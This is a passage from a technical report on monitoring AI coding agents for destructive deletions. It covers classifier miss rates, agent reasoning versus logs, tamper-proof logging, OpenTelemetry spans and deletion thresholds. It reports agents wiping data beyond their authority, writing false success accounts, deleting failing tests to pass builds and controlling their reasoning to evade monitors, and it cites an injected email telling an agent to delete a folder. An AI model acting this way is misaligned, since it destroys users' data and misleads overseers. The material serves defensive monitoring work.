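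Other researchers found a much higher miss rate in a stress test, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises. The test used 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how many objects a command would affect and how risky the environment was. Across 253 actions, auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of those that were permitted. Some actions never reached the classifier because auto mode lets certain calls through unchecked, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among those that reached it. The researchers wrote their scenarios to be difficult, while Anthropic's cases came from real work, so neither their miss rate nor Anthropic's is a general error rate.

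The approval prompts that auto mode replaces may be no safer than auto mode. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had inserted, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic cited the study as its reason for making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. A person who approves a command after reading the agent's explanation is also relying on the agent's account, though the figures don't separate misses caused by the explanations from those caused by inattention.

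Auto mode is only partly independent of the agent. Its classifier doesn't use the agent's prose and works when there is none, but its input includes requests that the agent wrote, and both the classifier and the agent are Claude models. It also skips file edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that people can review them through version control. That is reasonable for committed files, but it doesn't help someone when the agent empties a file containing uncommitted work. The classifier runs before the action, so it has no effect record to use.

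### The case for reading the reasoning

The best reason to read the agent's account is that its reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions hide. Deleting a failing test may look like tidying up, unless the agent has just written that the test is correct and that deleting it will make the build pass. A monitor that reads only tool calls would miss this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls such reasoning "a rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and recommends it as one layer of monitoring among several.

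*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compares monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Access helped when an agent mentioned a hidden task in its reasoning but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The researchers still kept the actions-only monitor as their main design, because reasoning can be unavailable and may not reflect what the model is doing.

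OpenAI's system card has a larger comparison, in which a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what Astra had done in each of a range of tasks, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Besides the task, this monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final messages, or all of them. OpenAI scored the results by multiplying the share of positive cases that the monitor identified by the share of negative cases that it cleared. A monitor that identified 80% of the positive cases and cleared 90% of the negative ones would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

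Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning scored substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. An operator who ignores the reasoning therefore loses useful information.

This evidence applies less directly to deletions, however. Many of the questions concerned influences on an answer or the steps of a solution, which leave little trace in a log. OpenAI found that for many types of severe misbehaviour, highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without any reasoning. Reasoning helps more with subtle cases, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's "action-only" monitor still read Astra's final messages, which this report counts as part of the agent's account. The comparison therefore shows what reasoning adds to actions and final messages together, and doesn't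 test a monitor that reads only logs.

The reasoning behind an accidental deletion also usually shows no bad intent. Anthropic notes that this makes overeager agents hard to catch. An agent deletes something it thinks is in the way, and its reasoning reads like ordinary problem-solving. The reasoning could still help if the model writes down a guess, such as "this is probably a staging volume".

Models may not keep writing such things down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. But in a test called Destructive Actions, Astra's reasoning was less revealing even at the same length.

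Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning much better than its predecessors. OpenAI tested models with instructions such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded, but monitors with access to its actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning.

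OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions, and that it has found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. OpenAI still reads Astra's reasoning in its own monitoring. But the decline makes some of the favourable results harder to interpret. In simulated work on 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, a category that includes deleting cloud data without approval, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Because OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less that a monitor would flag, although its better results in other tests suggest that much of the improvement is real.

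The reasoning of later models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. An operator choosing a monitor today still has to plan for models whose readable reasoning reveals less than it does now.

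### Letting the account raise alarms but not cancel them

One compromise is for the monitor to use the agent's account to raise alarms but never to cancel them. If the agent writes "I may have deleted the wrong folder", the monitor alerts somebody even when the logs look normal. An alarm from the logs stays open even if the agent writes "this folder was only a test copy". Reading the account then can't increase the number of missed deletions, but it does lead to extra false alarms.

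Suppose a log monitor has the same error rates as auto mode, missing 17% of dangerous actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. Suppose a second monitor, which reads the agent's account, catches half of those misses but flags 2% of harmless actions (both figures are invented). If either monitor can flag an action, together they would miss 8.5% of dangerous actions and flag between 2% and 2.4% of harmless ones, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. For 10,000 harmless calls, that means at least 200 false alarms, compared with 40 from the log monitor alone. Whatever the second monitor's actual error rates, the combination would produce at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

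A monitor that relies on the agent's account can raise false alarms, because the account includes things that the agent tried, reversed or only considered. OpenAI found that its monitor wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning because the reasoning described shortcuts that the model had taken and then undone. An agent's reasoning about a cleanup is likely to mention many files that the agent decides to keep.

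Advani also trained small statistical classifiers on the wording of agents' closing messages. The best reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks, far better than the language models he used as judges, so the wording of a false account can help reveal that it is false. But when one classifier flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. Performance also fell sharply when Advani applied classifiers trained on airline tasks to shop tasks, or the reverse, so an operator would probably need training examples from its own systems.

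The operator can limit interruptions by treating alarms from the log differently from alarms based on what the agent writes. A log entry for a deleted production database can page an engineer at once, while a worrying sentence from the agent can first trigger an automatic check of the files or tables it mentions. Without a filter like this, anyone who can put text where the agent will read it could make the agent write alarming things until people stopped responding.

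The monitor should make two separate judgments. The first should use only the logs and the user's messages, because if one language model reads the logs and the agent's account together, a reassuring sentence in the account can make its judgment more lenient, whatever its instructions say. The second can add the account, and the monitor should act on whichever result is more serious.

A strict rule against using the agent's explanations to cancel alarms would make the monitor ignore some true statements. An agent may have deleted a copy that it made two minutes earlier, and its explanation may be the quickest way to find that out. The monitor can then look for the log entry that shows the copy being created and check that the original still exists. If both checks succeed, the monitor can close the alarm based on those records.

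## What to record, and at which point in the system

An operator can check an agent's explanation against the logs only if somebody decided beforehand what to log. Some of the necessary facts disappear along with the data. After an agent deletes a table, nobody can count its rows, and if the backups are gone too, it may be hard to find out how recent they were.

### The fields of a useful record

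| Field | Question it answers | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end time | When did the call run, and for how long? | Harness |
| Session and call identifiers | Which run of the agent made the call, and which other entries belong to it? | Harness |
| Tool name and version | Which program carried out the request? | Harness |
| Full arguments | What exactly did the agent request? | Harness |
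| Working directory | Which folder do the paths in the command start from? | Harness |
| Credential used | What gave the call permission? | Harness or target system |
| Target identifier | Which object did the call act on? | Target system |
| Environment | Was it production, staging or a test copy? | The operator's own inventory |
| Result | Did the call succeed, fail or time out? | Target system, through the harness |
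| Number of objects affected | How much changed? | Target system |
| Backup | What could the operator restore, and from when? | Backup system |

The times should come from synchronised clocks, because otherwise an investigator who combines two logs may put events in the wrong order. Recording both a start and an end time would also have shown what took nine seconds at PocketOS.

The log has to include each tool call's complete arguments. A log that keeps only the first 200 characters of a command may cut off the path at the end, which could be the only part that identifies what the agent deleted. If the command runs a script, such as `python cleanup.py`, the harness should also save a copy of the script, since the agent may later edit or remove it. The log should also include the working directory, because `rm -rf build` deletes a different folder depending on where the agent runs it.

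It helps to log the target both as the agent wrote it and as the system resolved it. If a command mistakenly deletes a home directory, for example, the written target might be `~` and the resolved target `/home/ana`. The environment recorded in the log, such as production or staging, should come from a list that the operator maintains, not from the agent.

A useful entry about backups gives the date of the newest copy, where it is stored, whether deleting the original would delete it too, and when somebody last restored from it successfully. Recording only whether a backup exists isn't enough, because PocketOS had a usable backup that was three months old. A nightly job can write these details to the log so that they are there before anything goes wrong.

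Some operators will also want to log what the model read before it acted. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the identifiers and sources of retrieved documents, with hashes of the passages the model received. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes.) One of the paper's examples is an email with instructions for the agent to delete a project folder "to clear the cache". This is a position paper, and it proposes these records without testing them.

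### A deleted table, in full

Suppose a museum keeps its membership records in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and asks an agent to tidy up after a failed import. The agent deletes a table. A complete record of this invented case might look like this:

```json
{
  "request": {
    "started": "2026-10-02T09:14:07Z",
    "session_id": "sess-0412",
    "call_id": "call-0037",
    "tool": "execute_sql",
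    "tool_version": "2.3.1",
    "arguments": {"query": "DROP TABLE donations_import;"},
    "working_directory": "/srv/membership-site",
    "credential": "role site_migrator, key ending 91c4"
  },
  "effect": {
    "ended": "2026-10-02T09:14:08Z",
    "call_id": "call-0037",
    "target": "db-main-2 / members / public.donations_import",
    "result": "DROP TABLE, committed",
    "objects_affected": {"tables": 1, "rows": 48210}
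  },
  "context": {
    "environment": "production",
    "latest_backup": "2026-10-02T02:00:00Z",
    "backup_location": "separate storage account",
    "last_restore_test": "2026-09-14",
    "approval": "not known"
  }
}
```

The harness wrote the first part. On its own, it shows that an agent requested the deletion of a table called `donations_import`, a name that suggests leftover data. It doesn't show which of the museum's databases held the table, how large the table was or whether the deletion worked.

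The second part supplies these facts, but not all of them come from PostgreSQL's reply. When a command like this succeeds, PostgreSQL returns only "DROP TABLE", with no row count, so the figure of 48,210 has to come from a count or an estimate made before the call ran. The word "committed" is needed because the reply alone doesn't prove that the table is permanently gone. PostgreSQL can undo a `DROP TABLE` until the surrounding transaction commits.

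The third part comes from the museum's inventory and backup system. The newest backup is recent and tested, but it was made seven hours and fourteen minutes before the deletion, so any donations entered that morning may be lost. Nobody has yet established whether an authorised person wanted the deletion.

The first two parts both contain `call-0037`, a correlation identifier, which is a value copied into several logs so that an investigator can join entries about the same action. PostgreSQL doesn't generate it, so the harness has to send it with the query, for instance in an SQL comment, and the database has to be set up to log it. Without it, the museum would have to match the entries by time and table name, which gets unreliable when several agents or people share a database.

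### A standard format for tool runs

Operators can use an existing format for the request part. The open-source project OpenTelemetry standardises how programs report their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an entry called `execute_tool` for a single run of a tool. The entry is a span, a record of one operation with a beginning and an end. Spans from the same piece of work form a trace and share its identifier.

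An `execute_tool` span has eight attributes. Only `gen_ai.operation.name`, which marks the span as a tool run, is always required, but a failed run must also have an `error.type`. The specification recommends including the tool's name, type and description, and the call's identifier. The remaining two, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, are opt-in, so a program that follows the conventions records them only if somebody turns them on. The specification warns that both may contain sensitive information.

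With the default settings, the museum's span would show that a tool named `execute_sql` ran at 09:14 for about a second without an error. An operator couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted a table or counted its rows. Recording the tool's arguments is therefore the most important change for detecting deletions.

Even with both opt-in attributes, the span has no dedicated fields for the credential, the target, the environment, the number of objects affected or the backup. It also lacks the session and the agent, which are recorded on the span for the agent's whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's identifier and version there, along with a conversation identifier that serves as the session number. An investigator can link the two spans through the trace if the system kept both.

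The trace of a destructive action may not have been kept, because many systems save money by sampling, which means keeping only some of their traces. Sampling is reasonable for measuring response times, but a destructive action may happen once in a million calls. Under the specification, programs should supply the operation name when they create the span, so a sampling rule can identify tool runs and keep all of them. Operators should use such a rule and make sure it also keeps the parent spans.

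For tools that run over the Model Context Protocol, the conventions include a similar span on each side of the connection. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from the database vendor Greptime, the agent and the server used to produce separate traces with nothing to link them. Now, if both sides pass on the trace identifier, the server's span appears under the harness's span for the same call.

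Greptime's May 2026 examples also include the attribute `mcp.session.id`. Servers that follow the July edition can't supply it because that edition has no sessions, so the trace identifier and the harness's own session number have to replace it.

The conventions aren't finished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, `open-telemetry/semantic-conventions-genai`, which the project created in May 2026. According to TrueFoundry (2026), another vendor, the repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. Attribute names can therefore still change, as when `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, and older logging libraries keep using their old names by default. An alert that searches for a new name won't fire on logs that use the old one, so it is worth storing the conventions' version with each entry and testing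 the alerts after every upgrade.

### Harness, gateway, operating system and target

The harness is the natural place to log requests. It has the tool's name, the arguments, the session number and the user's messages, and its log contains little unrelated to the agent. But it can't log what a command does after it has started. If the agent runs a script that deletes 3,000 files, the harness logs only the command and whatever the script prints.

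A company that uses several harnesses may prefer to log at a gateway, a server placed between the harnesses and their tools. The gateway can keep the full request and response for every call that passes through it, in one format and off the developers' machines. It does not record calls that take another route, such as the direct request to Railway at PocketOS.

The operating system can log program starts, network connections and file deletions, whatever tool or script caused them. The most complete logs come from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file operation and network connection. On Linux, these logs often rely on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. They are good records of what happened to local files, but they don't include the tool or the session, and they mix the agent's activity with that of every other program on the machine.

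A kernel-level record is much weaker evidence when the data is on somebody else's computer. A harmless request to list Railway's volumes would have produced much the same entry as the deletion.

The target's audit log is the best evidence of a remote deletion, because a cloud service or database can log the change however the request arrived. It can also cover people and ordinary scripts, so the operator can check whether one of them made the change. Its main weakness is that it usually identifies the credential and not the agent, so if a developer and three agents share one token, their deletions look the same in the log.

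Audit logs also depend on settings that many customers never check. A cloud service may log the deletion of a whole storage bucket by default but log the deletion of individual objects only if the customer turns that on, and a database may not log queries until someone turns on query logging. The provider may also control the log, as Railway did. An operator should find out in advance which deletions the log covers, how long entries take to appear and how to get them in an emergency.

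For remote data, the harness log and the target's audit log are the most useful pair. Local files have no separate target system, so kernel-level records take the place of the audit log.

### How much of an agent's activity each position covers

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) set out to measure the coverage of controls, which are programs that check an agent's actions against a policy and can often block them. A control can check only the actions that pass the point where it is installed, and a log can likewise record only what passes the point where logging happens.

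They list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a command that starts another program or a direct network connection. They then compare eight designs and work out whether each would check each path. "Checked" means that the path crosses the control. A path can also be prevented, for example because a firewall blocks it, or missed. For some combinations, the answer depends on how the operator has set up the system. Counting up the results in their table gives the following:

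| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the setup | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The harness's checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
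| A policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Control in the kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every design except the one in the kernel misses five kinds of activity: file and network operations that the harness process performs directly, requests relayed through another program on the same machine, jobs handed to a scheduler, background processes that outlive the call that started them, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. None of these is suspicious in itself. For example, agents start background processes to run test servers.

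Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks covers no more paths, but it gives more detail about the calls it handles. A kernel-level control misses only tools that work entirely in the harness's memory, which cannot by themselves delete a file or contact a server. Its coverage of scheduled jobs depends on which operations it monitors.

These numbers count kinds of path, not actions. An agent might make nearly all its changes through one well-covered path, or through one that the operator doesn't log. Most of the table comes from reasoning about the designs, not from tests. Toyoda and colleagues rate two paths as possibly checked when the operator uses only a gateway, but as missed when the operator combines that gateway with the harness's checks. These ratings are hard to reconcile, because adding a check shouldn't reduce coverage.

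Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis with 15 actions that represent four of the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and eight were direct operations that wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. A program replayed the same actions through a real harness each time, without a language model, while a separate eBPF sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. They then compared each control's records with the sensor's.

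The results matched the analysis for the designs outside the kernel. Together, the harness's checks and a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions went ahead without any check.

The kernel control, a research system named ActPlane, did the reverse. It checked seven actions, allowing six and blocking one, and missed eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message. A kernel control could in principle check the paths those tool calls take, but the particular kernel operations ActPlane attached to didn't cover them. It missed the network message because of a documented gap. The 13 paths in the table are therefore an upper limit for the kernel position, and a real product may cover far fewer.

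The harness's checks covered the seven tool calls and ActPlane covered seven of the eight direct operations, so together they would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Nobody ran them together, but this is a good argument for logging at more than one level, which Toyoda and colleagues also recommend. Logging at several levels takes some effort, because ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions they tried.

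The study has limits as a guide to detecting deletions. A deletion marked "checked" could still be allowed under a badly written policy. None of the eight direct operations was a deletion, and none of the eight designs includes the target's own audit log, which could reveal a remote deletion whichever path the request took. An operation marked "missed" might still be logged. The harness's permission checks miss direct operations, including edits made with a built-in file editor, but the model makes a tool call to use that editor, and the harness could presumably log the call.

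Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues attempted an action that the policy had to block, and they began only once the refusal appeared in the control's records. An operator can test a log in a similar way by having an agent delete a dummy file and a dummy table through each route it normally uses, then looking for the entries. This can reveal missing entries without risking real data.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

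Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry, the data a system reports about itself, among the attacks on applications built around language models. An agent can also destroy this data by accident. If the harness saves its log in the project folder and the agent deletes that folder, the record of the deletion is lost too.

The log should leave the agent's machine as soon as possible and go to storage that none of the agent's credentials can write to, which in practice means a separate account with its own administrators. The harness or a forwarding program needs permission to send new entries but not to change or delete old ones. Many storage services can also lock an entry for a fixed period, so that even an administrator can't remove it early.

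An agent with administrator rights on its own machine may still be able to stop the forwarding program. That program should send the log server a short "still running" message every minute or so, and the server should raise an alarm when these messages stop. The alarm can't recover the missing entries, but the operator learns when the gap began.

A hash chain can reveal later changes. Let *r_i* be the *i*-th record and H a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same output. Starting from an agreed value *h_0*, the log server computes

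`h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)`

Each hash is computed from the current record and the previous hash, so it depends on every earlier record. Suppose the log has 100 entries and the fortieth describes the deleted table. If somebody edits that entry, *h_40* changes, and so does every later hash up to *h_100*. An auditor who recomputes the chain will get a different final value from the one the server stored. Removing or moving the entry also changes the final value.

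A hash chain reveals tampering only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of a later hash. Anyone who can rewrite a whole 100-entry log can edit entry 40 and recompute all the hashes after it, and the chain will look valid. They could also cut off the last ten entries, since the first 90 still form a valid chain. The log server should therefore regularly send its latest hash and entry number to a different system. If it does so once a minute, at most the last minute of entries lacks this protection.

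The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the server received it, or reveal an event that nobody recorded. If an agent deletes a volume through a direct connection, the gateway's chain remains valid because the deletion never passed through the gateway. Numbering calls at the harness helps find entries lost on the way to the log server, but not calls that the harness never logged. Comparing independent logs is the better safeguard. If the target's audit log shows a deletion with no matching request from any harness, a person or an ordinary script may have made it, but someone should investigate.

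### Secrets and personal data

The full arguments of a tool call are the most useful part of the record, but also the most dangerous to store, because they can contain credentials. A log of the complete `curl` command at PocketOS would have given anyone who read it a working token for the company's Railway account.

The best solution is to keep secrets out of the arguments. The harness or gateway can hold the credential and add it to the request after the model has written it, so the credential never appears in the model's context or the log. This doesn't help if the agent finds a token in a file, as it did at PocketOS. The harness should also search the arguments for secrets before logging them and replace each secret with a label such as "key ending 91c4", so the operator can still see when two calls used the same credential.

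Automatic redaction that looks for long strings of random letters and digits will catch many tokens, but it may also remove the volume identifier, leaving a record that no longer shows what the agent deleted. The filter should leave known target fields alone, and the operator should test it on real deletion requests as well as on fake passwords.

Tool results are more likely than tool calls to contain personal data. A query that lists a museum's members would copy their names and addresses into the log, where more people might be able to read them. For calls that only read data, recording the number of rows returned is usually enough. For calls that change data, the operator needs the details, though even a deletion request may contain someone's email address.

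Tool-call arguments can contain sensitive material and are best stored the way OpenTelemetry's conventions suggest storing the model's input and output messages. The main log holds only a reference, and the full text goes into separate storage with its own access rules. Most engineers could then search the log for deletions without seeing customers' data, and an investigator could request the full text when an alarm warranted it.

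Separate storage also makes it easier to delete personal data without breaking a hash chain. Removing a name from a chained record would break the chain, so the record can contain a hash of the full text instead. The chain then stays valid if the operator deletes the text, though nobody can check afterwards what the text was. Somebody could still identify a short text, such as an email address, by hashing guesses and comparing the results. To prevent this, the operator should add a long random value to the text before hashing and delete that value together with the text.

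### How long to keep the records

The records need to last longer than it usually takes someone to notice a loss. A company notices a missing production database within minutes, but it might not miss an archive until the annual audit. Shortening a backup's retention period can also cause a deletion weeks after the tool call. But keeping everything for years is expensive and means more personal data could leak.

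It makes sense to keep some fields longer than others. Times, identifiers, tool names, targets and object counts take up little space and contain few personal details, so an operator might keep them for two years. It could delete the full arguments and results after six months, unless investigators need them. These periods are only examples, and a company that checks its archives once a year would want to keep the arguments longer.

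The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. Their providers, and the organisations that use them, will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

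Most coding agents will fall outside these rules, because being able to delete a database doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. The same agent could come under them if a company used it to sort job applications.

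## Recognising bulk deletion and modification

Request and effect records let a monitor measure how much an agent has deleted or changed. The number of delete calls is a poor measure, because one command can delete a folder however many files it holds, while an agent that removes 50 temporary files one at a time makes 50 calls and does no harm. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos when it was supposed to clean up temporary files for a venture capitalist named Davidov. It worked through the terminal, so the photos never went to the Trash, but Davidov later recovered them from iCloud with help from Apple support.

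Some commercial monitoring still counts calls. Mooney's *MCP security risks* describes a rule from the monitoring company Datadog that raises an alert when the number of tool calls to a server departs from its usual level. The rule is meant to detect attacks and misconfigured servers, and it suits that purpose. It might raise an alert for the 50 temporary files, but a single call that deletes 15,000 photos would hardly change the call count.

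### Count, share and rate

Let *n* be the number of distinct objects that the agent deleted or modified in a given session during a time window of length *T*, and let *N* be the number of objects in the collection when the window began. A collection can be a folder, a database table, a storage bucket or all of a company's servers. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the count *n* reaches 100, the share *n*/*N* reaches 20% or the rate *n*/*T* reaches 12 per ten minutes (all invented figures).

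| Measure | Formula | A loss it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count | *n* | An agent deletes all eight signed contracts in a folder |
| Share | *n* / *N* | An agent deletes 20,000 of ten million customer records, or 0.2% |
| Rate | *n* / *T* | An agent deletes six files every ten minutes, or 864 a day |

Over a single fixed window, the count and the rate give the same information, so a monitor should measure the count and the share over the whole session and the rate over a few minutes.

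The objects counted have to be distinct because an agent may save the same file 50 times while editing it, which produces 50 log entries but only one changed file. It also makes sense to leave out objects that the agent created in the same session, because otherwise a test run that creates and removes 500 temporary files looks like a harmful bulk deletion.

The share deleted depends heavily on which collection it is measured against. The eight contracts are 100% of their folder but only 0.01% of a disk with 80,000 files. A monitor can calculate the share for the folder, the folder above it and the whole project, then use the highest value. It needs to skip collections below a minimum size, perhaps five objects, because deleting the only file in a folder is also a loss of 100%. The number of objects in the collection, *N*, must come from an inventory made before the deletion.

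None of these measures works if an object that contains many others counts as one object in the log, as it did in the deletion at PocketOS.

### MITRE's detection strategy

MITRE's detection strategy DET0146, last modified in May 2026, is the closest thing to a standard method for detecting mass overwriting and deletion. Each of its six analytics describes a pattern to look for on one kind of system, the logs that would contain it and some fields that the operator can adjust.

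| System | Log sources | Adjustable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Program starts, file creations and file deletions, from Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon | `VolumeThreshold`, `TimeWindow`, `TargetFilename`, `ProcessCommandLine` |
| Linux | System calls that delete, open or write files or start programs, from the logging program auditd | `SyscallBurstRate`, `DeletedPathPattern`, `ExecutablePath` |
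| macOS | Deletion and overwriting commands and program exits | `CommandPattern`, `EntropyChangeRate` |
| Amazon's cloud | Deletions of buckets, database clusters, snapshots and virtual servers, from the audit log CloudTrail | `OperationType`, `UserAgent`, `RegionScope` |
| ESXi, which runs virtual machines | Deleted files and purged storage | `DatastorePath`, `InitiatingUser` |
| Containers | System calls that delete files or folders, and Docker events | `MountPoint`, `ContainerImage` |

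`VolumeThreshold` is the number of unique files deleted or modified within `TimeWindow`, the period in which the monitor groups rapid changes by the same process or user. It matches the count defined above. `SyscallBurstRate` is the rate of `unlink` and `unlinkat` system calls, which are requests from a program to the kernel to remove a file's name from a folder. When `rm -rf` deletes a folder of 15,000 photos, it makes roughly one such call per photo, so this field reflects the size of the loss even though the agent made only one tool call.

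In the cloud, the operator can use `OperationType` to link several destructive API calls made within a short time. This would help if an agent deleted 30 snapshots in a minute, but not if it deleted one volume.

MITRE gives no values for these fields, which is sensible because a normal rate on a build server would be alarming on an archive. But no field measures what share of a collection is affected, so the eight contracts would go undetected unless the operator had marked their folder as sensitive. None of the analytics uses a database's own log, so they miss an `UPDATE` that changes every row. The cloud analytic lists deletions of buckets but not of objects inside a bucket. The Linux analytic does not list `rename`, although many programs save a file by writing a new copy and renaming it over the old one.

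Grouping events by process or user also works badly for agents. A harness often starts a new process for each shell command, so a thousand separate `rm` commands would appear as a thousand processes with one deletion each. Grouping by user combines the agent's deletions with those of the developer whose account it uses. The operator should group events by session if it can link the logs.

The `UserAgent` field, which holds the text a program sends to identify itself to a server, is even less useful. MITRE suggests flagging destructive actions by "non-console/API clients", meaning programs other than the web console where people manage their cloud accounts. Such actions can be suspicious if an administrator normally uses the console. But an AI agent normally uses the API or a command-line program, whether it is deleting an unneeded test server or a production database. If 99% of both its harmless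 and its destructive deletions come from such clients, the flag can't help distinguish between them. It can still reveal that a program is working in an account that only people should use.

### Setting a threshold

The operator has to supply the missing numbers. Suppose an agent deletes an average of four files every ten minutes in its ordinary work. If the deletions are independent of each other and occur at a steady average rate, the number in a window, *X*, follows a Poisson distribution:

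`P(X = k) = e^(-4) × 4^k / k!`

Adding up the probabilities for 0 to 11 deletions and subtracting the total from one gives

`P(X ≥ 12) ≈ 0.0009`

If the alarm goes off at 12 deletions, about one ordinary window in 1,100 would cause a false alarm. An agent working around the clock would go through 144 windows a day, so the operator could expect a false alarm about once a week.

Deletions are rarely independent. An agent that removes one file from an old build folder usually removes the rest. Suppose the agent deletes 40 files in one window out of every ten and none in the other nine. It still averages 4 deletions per window, but a tenth of its windows now exceed the threshold. That rate is over a hundred times the Poisson estimate and produces about 14 false alarms a day. The operator can check for this by comparing the variance of past counts with their mean. In a Poisson distribution the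 two are equal, but here the mean is 4 and the variance is 144.

An empirical baseline requires no assumption about how the counts are distributed. The operator collects counts from past windows and sets the threshold at a count that few of them reached. If only five of 5,000 past windows reached it, the expected false alarm rate is 0.1%, provided future work resembles past work. The operator needs several thousand windows to set a threshold this way, because a sample of 500 would probably not include a one-in-a-thousand count.

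For the agent that deletes 40 files at a time, an empirical threshold would have to be above 40, so it would miss the loss of 30 handwritten source files. With separate baselines, an operator can allow large deletions in build folders and set a much lower limit for source code and documents. The operator also needs to recalculate the baselines when the agent gets a new model or a new kind of task. If the past records include a destructive deletion that nobody noticed, the threshold will be too high.

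Fixed windows can hide a burst. If an agent deletes 11 files just before one window ends and 11 more just after the next begins, neither window reaches 12. A sliding window, which always covers the last ten minutes, would catch all 22. It also has more opportunities to reach a high count by chance, so its false alarm rate will be somewhat higher.

### Slow deletions

A threshold for each window also misses a small excess that lasts for hours. One remedy is a cumulative sum, which adds up the excess over time:

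`S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - 5)`

Here *x_t* is the number of deletions in window *t*, and *S_0* is zero. The 5 is an allowance slightly above the normal average of four. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 10, and an agent begins to delete six files in every window. The sum grows by 1 per window, so the alarm comes after ten windows, which is 100 minutes and 60 deletions. The threshold of 12 never triggers an alarm.

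A busy window followed by a quiet one has little effect, since a window with only three deletions lowers the sum by two. The `max` keeps the sum from falling below zero. Without it, 50 windows with no deletions overnight would lower the sum to -250, and the agent could delete hundreds of extra files the next day before the sum got back to zero.

The allowance limits what the method can detect. If an agent deleted exactly five files in every window, the sum would stay at zero indefinitely, although the deletions would add up to 720 files a day. With an allowance of 4.5, the method would detect this after 20 windows, but ordinary variation would cause more false alarms.

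Clustered deletions cause trouble here too, because a single window with 15 deletions raises the sum from zero to 10. The operator can cap each window's count at 12 for this calculation and rely on the empirical threshold to detect large bursts. One capped burst then adds seven to the sum, and two quiet windows remove that increase.

The monitor should keep a separate sum for each collection, not for each session. If the agent in the example started a new session every hour, a per-session sum would reach six and then reset to zero.

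### Commands that don't show their size

All these calculations need a count of affected objects. Effect records can provide that count after the deletion has begun, but to stop a command before it runs, a monitor must work out the count from the request.

In December 2025, a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository and lost most of the files on the machine. Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the user's Reddit post, in which Claude, after looking at the log, gives this as the command:

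`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

Willison (2025) quotes the same reply, so the public evidence is Claude's copy of the log entry, not the entry itself. The command would still explain the loss.

The shell splits this line at the spaces into the program `rm`, its options and four targets. The first three targets are ordinary folder names in a software project. The shell replaces the last one, `~/`, with the path of the home directory, such as `/Users/ana/`, before `rm` starts. `-r` deletes everything inside each folder, and `-f` turns off requests for confirmation. The four targets look similar in the command, but `plan/` might hold three files, while a home directory can easily hold several hundred thousand.

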